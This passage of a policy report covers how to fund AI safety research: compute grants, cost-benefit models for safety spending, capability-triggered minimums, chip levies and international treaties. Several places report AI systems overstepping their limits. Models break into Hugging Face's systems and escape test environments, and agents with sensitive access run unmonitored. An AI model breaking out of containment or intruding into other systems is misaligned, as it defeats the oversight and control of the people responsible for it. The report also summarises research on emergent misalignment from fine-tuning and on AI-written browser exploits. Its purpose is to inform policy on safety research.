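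Canada has committed more money. Its 2024 compute strategy had a budget of C$2 billion: up to C$1 billion for public systems, up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. The 2025 federal budget put about C$926 million over five years towards large public AI systems, though much of that money had already been set aside. None of these funds reserves a share for safety. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has its own budget of C$50 million over five years, equal to about 2.5 percent of the compute strategy's.

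### Charitable and company grants

Private grants are usually much smaller, but some are reserved for safety research. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, lends safety researchers time on a cluster of 80 A100s, Nvidia chips from the generation before the H100. By peak speed, 80 A100s equal about 25 H100s. In a year, the cluster could supply about as much compute as 22 Gateway awards.

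Thinking Machines, the AI company that Mira Murati founded, offers researchers credits of up to $50,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, that amount would rent 25,000 H100-hours, more than a Rapid Access award provides. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits for its models, which is enough for many evaluations but not for a large study.

A grant to Resolution, a safety research organisation, is much larger at $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional on hiring and compute needs. This condition is a sensible response to the absorption problem discussed under legal minimums, because the funder doesn't have to buy chips for people who haven't been hired yet. If all $52 million were spent on compute at $2 per GPU-hour, it would buy 26 million GPU-hours, about as much as Nvidia's pledge provides in a year.

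### Which experiments fit

Most outside safety experiments need far less compute than a frontier training run. The table below uses the same training compute formula and chip speed as before. University code often runs less efficiently, so the real figures could easily be twice as high.

| Job | FLOP | H100-hours | What would cover it in Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | 290 | A Gateway award, 34 times over |
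| Train a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^22 | 8,300 | A Gateway award |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 million | The largest Open Access award |
| Reach the EU's reporting threshold | 10^25 | 6.9 million | Most of the Open Access call's budget |
| Reach California's reporting threshold | 10^26 | 69 million | All of Isambard-AI for nearly a year and a half |

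Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, can produce important results with very little compute. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice. If each example is 500 tokens long, one pass through the data with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or less than half an hour on one H100.

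Small grants also suit tests of monitoring methods and much interpretability research, because researchers can study open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. Larger awards let researchers train models from scratch, which they need to do to learn how the choice of training data affects a model's later behaviour. Researchers cannot repeat such an experiment many times at frontier scale on any public machine.

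Whether that matters depends on how well findings carry over from small models to large ones. Betley and colleagues found the same effect in an open model and in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it was stronger in GPT-4o. A researcher with access only to the open model would have discovered the effect but underestimated how strong it was in GPT-4o.

### Access to the strongest models

Betley and colleagues could experiment on GPT-4o without having its weights because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. Outsiders can usually only send a closed model text and read its replies. This lets them test whether the model will help with a dangerous request, but not trace how it reached its answer or compare versions saved during training.

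Researchers would find it harder to get a frontier model's weights than to run the model. If one copy needs a few dozen chips, Isambard-AI could run a hundred copies. But a company that worries about foreign spies is unlikely to send its weights to a university computer with hundreds of users, and it has equally strong commercial reasons to refuse.

Researchers could instead send their experiments to the company, which would run the code on its own chips and return the results after checking that they did not reveal the weights. This would protect the model, but the company would have to supply staff as well as compute, and it could turn down experiments that might embarrass it. An outside body could choose the projects, much as UKRI does for AIRR. The AI Futures Project's idea of letting companies meet a safety minimum by donating compute would work better if the donation included this kind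 of access.

Public spending on chips therefore benefits research on open models most. A funder interested mainly in the newest closed models may gain more by negotiating access to them than by buying another thousand GPUs.

### Depending on a chip seller

*Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (The News International, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying of the pledge that "AI capability and safety must advance together". Many safety researchers would agree, but others think capability should wait. Nvidia sells more chips when AI grows faster, so a group that relies on it for experiments might hesitate to recommend a chip tax or a cap on training, even if nobody at Nvidia asked it to hold back.

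Nvidia could also influence the choice of topics. Radar Digital reports that the planned research includes work with OpenShell and Sentry, two Nvidia technologies for AI agents. Making them safer is worthwhile because other companies may use them, but Nvidia would have good commercial reasons to pay for that work anyway.

Britain already depends heavily on Nvidia. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, and in September 2025 the company announced plans to build commercial data centres in the UK with CoreWeave, Microsoft and Nscale. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Nvidia also plans to invest in five British startups. Researchers who write their software for Nvidia's chips have to adapt it before they can run it on others. Zenith's AMD chips offer an alternative, as long as UKRI helps researchers convert their software.

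These are reasons to attach conditions to the gift, though Britain would be foolish to refuse it. The terms are still open, so the government could ask for a selection panel that Nvidia does not control, a written right to publish without the company's approval, and a year's notice before any cut. It could also ask Nvidia to state the pledge in GPU-hours.

### Evidence on results

There is little evidence on how much research results from compute grants. The Center for AI Safety has credited its cluster with more than 100 papers. This shows that researchers use the cluster, but some of them would have found chips elsewhere, and the count doesn't show how many of the papers were important.

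Some evidence suggests that compute is not the main shortage. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in 2022, more said they would spend extra money on hiring than on compute. But few respondents worked on safety, and the survey came before the chatbot boom and the GPU shortage of 2026. A similar survey of safety researchers today could easily produce different results.

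AIRR could provide much better evidence at almost no cost. Officials choose partly at random among Gateway applications in the same tier, so the winners and losers of each draw should be similar on average. UKRI could follow both groups for two years and compare their papers, software and later grants. Losers can apply again, so UKRI would have to compare applicants by the result of their first draw, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. There may also be too few safety projects to study separately at first. UKRI would need to start labelling them now, which would also show how much of AIRR goes to safety.

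## Whether the spending can be justified without forecasting AI capabilities

Safety research competes with other uses of government and company money, so somebody has to show it is worth funding. The usual justification is a forecast that AI will soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Forecasters disagree widely, and a finance ministry may not want to rely on any of their forecasts. Charles Jones tried to work out the right amount to spend with a method governments already use for road safety and pollution.

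### Five percent of GDP

US agencies value each death that a safety rule prevents at about $10 million. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at this value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP. This is an upper limit because it assumes the money eliminates the whole risk.

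Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back on economic activity, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent. Median estimates of AI risk in surveys of researchers are far higher, at 5 to 10 percent. Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount to give up for Covid.

To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones builds a model in which people give up a share x of their income every year for T years. A catastrophe then kills everyone with probability

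δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−ax), where a = −T × ln(1 − ξ)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of this removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years, so spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. People keep raising x until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as the safety it would buy. In the baseline, they stop at 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

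Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 percent for δ₀. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

The zeros come from runs with a tiny risk, research that hardly works, or a mixture of the two. In the model, spending is worthwhile only if ξ × T × W is greater than about 1, where W is the value of the removable risk in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The product falls to 0.6 if research is five times less effective, or to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. In either case, even the first dollar spent brings less than a dollar of benefit. Raising the maximum risk from 2 percent to 10 percent reduces the zeros to 13 percent of runs and increases the average share to 20.7 percent.

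### A problem with the units

These percentages look far too high. In the baseline, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person at today's GDP. That spending lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. Even eliminating all the risk that spending can remove would be worth only $50,000 a person.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The risk formula counts ten years of spending, but the cost-benefit equation charges people for only one. Multiplying the cost by T corrects this. The best baseline share then drops to zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. By a rough estimate, the share of simulations with no spending rises from 33 to about 85 percent.

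Jones's conclusion can still hold after the correction, but only with different inputs. If research is as effective as in the baseline, some spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the survey medians, the best level of spending is 8.3 percent of GDP a year. The baseline also excludes people not yet born. If people value one future generation the size of today's population, as in one of Jones's variations, the best level is about 2.7 percent of GDP a year even with a 1 percent risk.

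A result from computer security supports the correction. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, spending on protection should never exceed about 37 percent of the expected loss. This limit also holds for a curve like Jones's if the loss includes only the risk that spending can remove. In the baseline case, the limit is then about $18,000 per person in total, or 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

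Jones has become more cautious about the wording, if not the model. The January 2025 version calls it "optimal" to invest at least 1 percent of GDP in most scenarios, while the March version says only that this "can be justified". In slides from August 2025, Jones describes $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, as "straightforward to justify". With the cost corrected, $100 billion would buy safety worth only about $40 billion to Americans in the baseline, so justifying even that amount requires assuming a higher risk, better research or some concern for people outside the model.

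### Whether the case needs a date or a probability

Only one of Jones's main inputs is a direct forecast of when AI will become dangerous. The table gives the uncorrected results of changing one input while keeping the others at baseline.

| Input | Kind of judgement | Values tested | Best share of GDP a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years until the danger, T | Capability forecast | 5 and 20 | 16.9% and 10.2% |
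| Risk with no spending, δ₀ | Risk judgement | 0.5% and 2% | 8.3% and 23.2% |
| Removable fraction of the risk, φ | How well research works | 0.2 and 0.8 | 5.9% and 20.8% |
| Effectiveness of spending, ξ | How well research works | 0.2 and 0.8 | 7.2% and 12.5% |
| Value of a life | Public policy | $5 million and $15 million | 8.3% and 20.2% |

The date makes less difference than the size of the risk or the fraction that research can remove. But judging the risk still involves forecasting capabilities, because AI can't kill everyone within ten years unless it becomes very capable by then. An article in DT Next calls Jones's risk figures "estimates, or guesstimates", which seems fair.

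A government can partly avoid this problem by asking how much good a particular budget would have to do to justify its cost. Suppose it spends $3 billion a year for ten years, the amount a 1 percent chip tax might raise. If the life of each of 340 million Americans is valued at $10 million, the benefit equals the $30 billion cost if the spending lowers the risk of extinction by one in 113,000.

| Risk of extinction without the research | Fraction of it that $30 billion must remove |
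| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 110 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 11 |

A modest budget can be justified without a date or a precise probability, as long as the probability is above some minimum and there is some reason to think that research can remove the required fraction of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent can support the same programme, but someone who puts it at one in a million can't.

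Jones's assumptions about effectiveness fail even this test, since $30 billion would remove only about one part in 2,800 of a 1 percent risk. However, the same assumptions imply that the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth. In a small field with obvious unfunded projects, the first billion could do much more, though nobody has measured this.

### Failures that have already happened

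The safety failures of 2026 can be cited in support of the spending without forecasting AI capabilities. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, lists several lapses by the company, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and letting agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored.

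AI also helps attackers. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which a freely downloadable model hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that thieves took billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the autumn. One estimate, which counts the theft as an AI attack, puts the damage at $3 billion to $6 billion.

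Actual losses can set a budget without any estimate of extinction risk. If AI attacks cost $5 billion a year, Gordon and Loeb's limit would allow up to $1.85 billion a year for preventing them. That is a lot of money for safety research, but most of it should probably go to faster patching and other computer security, because a safer model from OpenAI doesn't stop a criminal who has downloaded a different one.

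The lapses inside companies are better evidence for alignment and monitoring research. Some require only more care, since a company doesn't need new science to keep the wrong data out of a training run. Breakouts are harder to attribute to carelessness, and they are a good reason to study how models behave when they pursue a task too single-mindedly. But treating them as early signs of a catastrophe requires predicting the behavior of much more capable models.

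### Research that others can use for free

Companies tend to underfund research when most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a safety experiment costs $10 million and is worth $30 million to the world, but only $6 million of that goes to the company that runs it. The company won't run it, even though the world would gain a net $20 million. A grant of slightly more than $4 million would make the experiment profitable for the company.

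This argument works just as well if powerful AI is 30 years away. It also helps decide what to fund. Companies will pay for a technique that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, because it will earn back its cost. Public money is better spent on a method for detecting deception in any developer's models, or on a fair test that makes every company look bad.

But the argument shows only that companies spend too little, not how much more they should spend. It also applies to antibiotics and clean energy, and nobody concludes from it that a government should spend 5 percent of GDP on either. People who want a number tend to go back to Jones. For example, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's results to suggest $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the US alone. Three OOMs (orders of magnitude) is a factor of a thousand, and a thousandth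 of the lower figure is $290 million a year. Anthropic's safety compute alone may now cost about four times that, based on the earlier estimate of $1.2 billion a year.

### Starting before the need is certain

Some research takes so long that waiting for proof of danger would mean starting too late. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that, even with AI's help, researchers are more than a year or two away from being highly confident that they can align superintelligent AI, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

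Suppose the necessary research takes eight years, and the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20. Researchers who start now have a 60 percent chance of finishing in time, and those who start in four years have a 40 percent chance. If the danger could instead arrive at any time in the next 50 years, the chances are 84 and 76 percent. Starting early helps in both cases, but the gain is more than twice as large for people who expect the danger within 20 years.

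There is also a reasonable case for waiting, because researchers who start early may study systems that nobody will use by the time the danger arrives. Gan notes that in two earlier economic models of existential risk, by Jones and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, resources can shift towards safety later, as society grows richer and people gain less from extra consumption. Gan's own model instead supports spending early.

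The argument for starting early is strongest for whatever takes longest to develop, which is usually expertise. A new doctoral student needs about five years of training, while a government can rent chips within months if any are available. Early money is therefore better spent on salaries, fellowships and shared software than on a large block of compute. These are also fairly cheap, so less money is lost if the danger never arises.

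### Payments triggered by measured capability

A rule can also require more spending only when AI reaches a stated level, without setting a date. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more as capabilities rise further. The index combines results from many tests into one score, on a scale Epoch AI chose so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

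Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026 with a score of 174, which was 31 points below the trigger of 205. The best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, models would reach the trigger in early 2029.

Models could easily reach 205 sooner. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth in Anthropic's internal scores rose in early 2026 from about 15 points a year to 29 or 67, depending on where the new trend begins. Those scores are not directly comparable with the public index, but if the index rose at those rates, models would reach 205 in late 2027 at the slower rate or spring 2027 at the faster one. A trigger works with any of these dates, whereas a law that started the payments in January 2029 might be almost two years late.

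The proposal still needs judgements about risk to choose its two numbers. The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The 205 points depend on a comparison of disasters:

1. Chernobyl caused about $700 billion of damage.
2. The Binance theft caused $3 billion to $6 billion, at a time when the strongest public model scored 169.
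3. Every 5 points are assumed to double the danger, because a 5-point gain once roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that AI could complete.

Danger would have to double about seven or eight times to get from Binance to Chernobyl. That adds 34 to 39 points and gives a trigger between 203 and 208. ptd admits that the assumption in the last step is "heavily simplified and inaccurate". If danger doubled every 10 points instead, the trigger would be between 238 and 248.

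A trigger at 205 would also come very late. The AI Futures Project's model puts top-expert-dominating AI at about 210 points, which the current trend would reach only four months later. Companies would increase safety compute just as the most valuable time to use it was running out. ptd concedes that 25 percent at that stage is far too little and mainly wants to set a precedent.

A sliding scale would be better. The minimum could be 5 percent of R&D compute at 175 points on the index and rise two percentage points for every three index points, reaching 25 percent at 205. At the current trend, the minimum would rise about nine percentage points a year, which would give safety teams some time to grow. A quarter of R&D compute is about four times the share that EconoTimes reports for Anthropic. A quarter of all compute would be about eight times that share, if half of the total goes to R&D.

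Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166 points, a gap equal to about five months of progress. Epoch AI may also recalibrate the scale as it adds models and tests, so a contract or law would have to name one version of the index. A company could delay the trigger by keeping its best model for internal use, so evaluators would have to test unreleased models too.

Drafters would also have to decide which company's score sets the minimum. Lifland notes that conditional rules can bind one company and not another. If each company's own score set its minimum, the leader would pay while its closest rivals spent everything on catching up. Using the highest score in the industry for every company would avoid this, though a company far behind the leader might reasonably object.

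Other triggers could be met much sooner. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may imminently meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A rule tied to that definition might take effect within months, while one tied to 205 points might take two years.

Kaplan explains that each limit on pretraining loss proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist would apply only until a company could understand and monitor AI well enough. A funding rule could likewise let the required share fall again once researchers reached such a milestone. Spending would then depend on research results as well as on the danger.

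A fixed share needs no trigger, and in Gan's model committing to one early has little downside unless safety research also advances capability. But plans with fixed shares can still depend on forecasts. The AI Futures Project would temporarily pause model improvement before applying its fixed shares, though it would consider skipping the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

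### The sceptics' case

The four arguments support some spending on safety research, but setting the amount requires a forecast. None of the arguments is enough to decide between $300 million and $30 billion, and a sceptic could accept all four and still prefer the smallest budget proposed. Observed losses come closest to providing a basis for an amount, but they support spending on computer security more than on alignment.

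The lack of evidence on effectiveness is a more serious problem. Jones assumed a wide range for effectiveness, and Gan set it so that safety research would match the assumed effect of a pause. Neither assumption is based on measurements of what safety research has achieved. Researchers can count papers, or record how often a technique catches a misbehaving model in a test, but they can't yet use either measure to estimate how much the research reduces catastrophic risk. Some of a new research budget should therefore pay for finding out which research works. Britain's random draws for computing time offer one cheap way to do this.

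The money also has other uses. Charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for roughly $5,000, so $3 billion could in principle save 600,000 people. To match that, safety research costing the same amount would have to cut the risk of human extinction by about 0.0075 percentage points, or one in 13,000. That is about 85 times the reduction needed to justify the spending at the $10 million that US agencies count per American life. No net programme could absorb $3 billion a year at $5,000 per life saved, but the comparison shows that spending can pass an American cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money.

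Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the whole approach. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast, and they expect people to stay in control. They have also argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to base them on. If they are right, no one can responsibly supply a value for Jones's δ₀.

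They still want governments to fund research on AI risks, with more attention to how people misuse AI in practice and less to what models might do in a laboratory. They also favour incident reporting, technical expertise inside government and stronger defences for the systems attackers target, such as email and computer networks. Much of this needs staff and data more than chips. They would give low priority to large grants of compute for aligning superintelligence.

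Events since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote have made part of their view harder to defend. The best ECI score rose by about 27 points between April 2025 and November 2026, but rapid progress in the laboratory is compatible with the slow adoption they mainly predict. Models also escaped from test environments, which is harder to reconcile with their view because it shows developers losing control of particular systems, if only briefly.

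A government can fund better incident data, tests of monitoring systems and research on containing AI agents without deciding between Jones's view and that of Narayanan and Kapoor, because this work would be useful whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or a catastrophic one. The two sides disagree much more about research on aligning systems that don't exist yet, and a capability trigger would help most with that part of the budget.

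## Which instruments could work across borders

Britain already runs a safety research fund that other governments and several AI companies pay into. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners have since raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

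### A fund that needs no common law

*The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists partners including the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), and charities, research funders and investors.

More than 800 applications came in from 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and the winning projects come from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, won a grant for an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A Stanford group is testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict.

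The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes awards that combine money for salaries, compute credits and expert advice, and mentions academic teams, start-ups and independent researchers as possible applicants. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the UK government announced up to £5 million in credits from Amazon Web Services and that Anthropic also supplies compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, the full £5 million would buy about 3.3 million GPU-hours. If divided equally, each project would get about 56,000, more than five times the largest Gateway award on Isambard-AI.

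Joint research funding doesn't require countries to agree on AI law or inspect data centres. Each partner contributes under its own rules, and each grant recipient signs a grant agreement. Canada can contribute without defining a frontier developer, and a physicist at Stanford can accept a grant without Congress passing a law.

But voluntary funds tend to be too small. Suppose a project costs £10 million and is worth £3 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain £20 million by funding it, yet no country would pay for it alone, and each would do best if the other nine paid. OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover about four hours of its reported 2025 spending on cloud compute. Voluntary funds can also stop. The AI Security Institute had planned a second round for summer 2026, but applications are closed and it now considers a similar programme unlikely that year. It does expect to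 offer other academic grants.

### Thresholds that differ

Compulsory instruments could raise more money, but they have to work when companies operate in several countries. For example, a company could have its head office in California, its training data centre in Canada and many of its customers in France. In this example, Canada has no reporting threshold.

If the company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's. It must report the model to the EU because it sells the model in France, wherever the chips are. Canada could inspect the data centre most easily, but it has no right to a report. If the company left the EU market, it would not have to report the model to any of the three. In practice, the strictest large market sets the threshold for everyone who wants to sell there. This works less well for models used only internally, because the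 EU's duties mainly apply to models on the market.

Regulators also have to count operations in the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a rule for this in a draft treaty. Regulators would count a training run's operations both in the format the developer used and after conversion to 16-bit operations, a standard level of precision, and take the higher figure. If a regulator instead counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 8-bit operations would count as 0.6 × 10^25, below the EU's threshold.

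A company could satisfy several regulators with one report if it used the lowest reporting threshold, answered every regulator's questions and met the shortest deadline. New York and California set different deadlines for reporting safety incidents, and the EU's code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The company could meet the shortest applicable deadline by sending every regulator a brief first notice, then add details later. SB 53 already lets California accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, and lawmakers could extend that to foreign rules. Regulators would still need an agreement on sharing trade secrets.

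*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, proposing an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear programmes. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Canada would then have to regulate the data centre or lose access to new chips for it. A shared reporting system would give governments a common list of companies to charge, though it would not pay for research by itself.

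### Three places to collect a levy

Suppose the company buys $10 billion of chips for its Canadian data centre in a year, spends $20 billion on AI development worldwide and sells $2 billion of services in France. A 1 percent levy would raise $100 million if it applied to the chip purchases, $200 million if it applied to the development spending and $20 million if it applied to the French sales.

| Where the levy applies | Who collects it | Revenue | Main weakness |
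| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the chips are | Canada | $100 million | The company can build its next data centre elsewhere |
| Where the company is | United States | $200 million | Few countries have a frontier developer to tax |
| Where the customers are | France | $20 million | It misses training and internal use |

If all three countries charged a levy, the company would pay $320 million, and some of its activity would be charged more than once. A treaty could let it deduct the Canadian levy from the American one. Without a treaty, each country has some reason to keep its own rate low and hope that the others don't.

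The global minimum corporate tax was designed to limit how far countries undercut each other's taxes to attract companies. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent on their profits in every country. If a company pays less in one country, that country can charge the difference first. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and after that, other countries where the group operates. A country therefore gains little by keeping its tax below 15 percent, because another government can collect the difference.

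A chip levy could follow these steps. If the agreed minimum were 1 percent and Canada charged only 0.4 percent, or $40 million, the United States could collect the other $60 million. If the United States refused, France could collect it.

The minimum tax is now law in dozens of countries, including Canada, France and Britain, but the United States never adopted it. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the second and third steps because those groups already face American minimum taxes. The first step still applies to them. A similar exemption would badly weaken a chip levy, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American. In the example, nobody would collect the missing $60 million unless the US government chose to.

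Taxing customers' purchases has also caused disputes. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. France has kept a similar tax since 2019 despite American threats of tariffs. A token tax that went to the customer's country would probably meet the same opposition.

A low levy on chips looks like the easiest instrument to start without a treaty, since few companies would move a $10 billion data centre to avoid a single payment of $100 million. Governments could also collect their own levies and pool the money. If Canada put a tenth of its $100 million into the Alignment Project, the fund would grow by more than a quarter.

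### Inspecting a data centre in another country

A minimum share of compute for safety research is harder to enforce abroad because someone has to check how the company uses its chips. California can demand the company's records, but it can't send inspectors into Canada without permission.

Governments have secured inspections abroad by controlling access to their markets. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects foreign drug factories and can block imports from those that refuse. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges unless US inspectors could examine their auditors. China agreed in 2022, and the first inspections took place in Hong Kong. The EU could likewise require an audit of an AI company's Canadian data centre before the company can sell in France, although Canada would still have to allow the audit.

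Imperfect audits also weaken a safety minimum less than they weaken a cap on capability research. Suppose a company has a million chips and hides 200,000 of them abroad. Under a 5 percent minimum, it reserves 40,000 chips for safety research instead of 50,000, so hiding chips frees only 10,000 for other uses. Under a cap, it could use all 200,000 hidden chips for capability research.

Governments would have to agree on which chips count. If California applied its 5 percent requirement only to chips in California, a company could avoid most of it by building elsewhere. If California and Canada both applied 5 percent to the company's worldwide compute, they should let the same safety research count towards both requirements. Otherwise a company with a million chips would need to reserve 100,000 for safety research.

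The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to find it harder to agree on outside auditors than a single government would to choose its own. Each country might want deeper access, backed by devices that monitor network traffic. AI systems could do some of the auditing, because the inspected side could wipe their memories afterwards. Compulsory publication of the safety research would also help, since a foreign regulator could read the results without a site visit.

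### Plan A and the draft treaty

Two detailed proposals would limit AI development through an agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prevent superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially decades.

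| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit | A ceiling on AI capability that both countries raise together | A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, with approval needed above 10^22 |
| Who regulates companies | Each country, while others verify | Each country, under limits overseen by the US and China |
| Source of money | Trading in permits for compute | Contributions from the countries on the governing council |
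| Use of the money | A dividend for citizens | The coalition's budget |
| Safety research | A pause of about ten years in which AI systems do much of the work | No article funds it, but the appendices call for it |

Plan A relies on keeping track of chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would jointly control new chips and trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, which they would move into data centres that both could audit. The plan calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars.

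In the mid-2030s the countries would pause AI development once systems match top human experts. Billions of copies of these systems would then work on alignment inside secure data centres. Companies would also have to publish nearly all their AI research, which would help outside safety researchers. The plan spends the permit money on other things, though even a small share would be a large sum. At $25,000 per person, the dividend for 340 million Americans would start at $8.5 trillion a year in 2033, and 1 percent of that would be $85 billion.

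The plan puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if they do. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan lacks procedures for making decisions. This would matter for research funding because the two governments would have to agree on which alignment methods should get compute and when the results justified raising the ceiling.

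Scher and colleagues are more specific about institutions. A council, initially just the United States and China, would have to agree on every new decision, and a technical body would run the inspections. Each country would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and update its declaration at least every 90 days. Inspectors could use cameras and power measurements, or rerun a declared job to check that it was what the operator claimed.

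Inspectors could visit a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, but only if the whole council approved, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would partly make up for this by supporting each country's independent intelligence work and offering whistleblowers protection and asylum.

The treaty would pay for research into better ways to monitor chips, but it doesn't reserve money for alignment. The appendices suggest funding safety research and evaluations now, and later directing the world's capacity towards the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. Adding a funding article would be fairly simple, because the chip register could also be used to collect a tax. A charge of $175 a year per H100-equivalent would raise more than $2 billion a year, about as much as a 1 percent tax on computing time priced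 at $2 an hour.

Safety researchers would also face the treaty's limits. They could still fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens without approval, since this takes only 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens would be illegal unless the technical body granted an exception. Even the Center for AI Safety's cluster of 80 older chips is slightly too big to avoid monitoring. The technical body can make exceptions for safety evaluations, and it would need to do the same for other safety research.

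### The American lead over China

The usual objection to such limits is that the United States would lose its lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) replies that the lead that matters is in compute, and the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean that companies do less frontier research while continuing to sell AI services.

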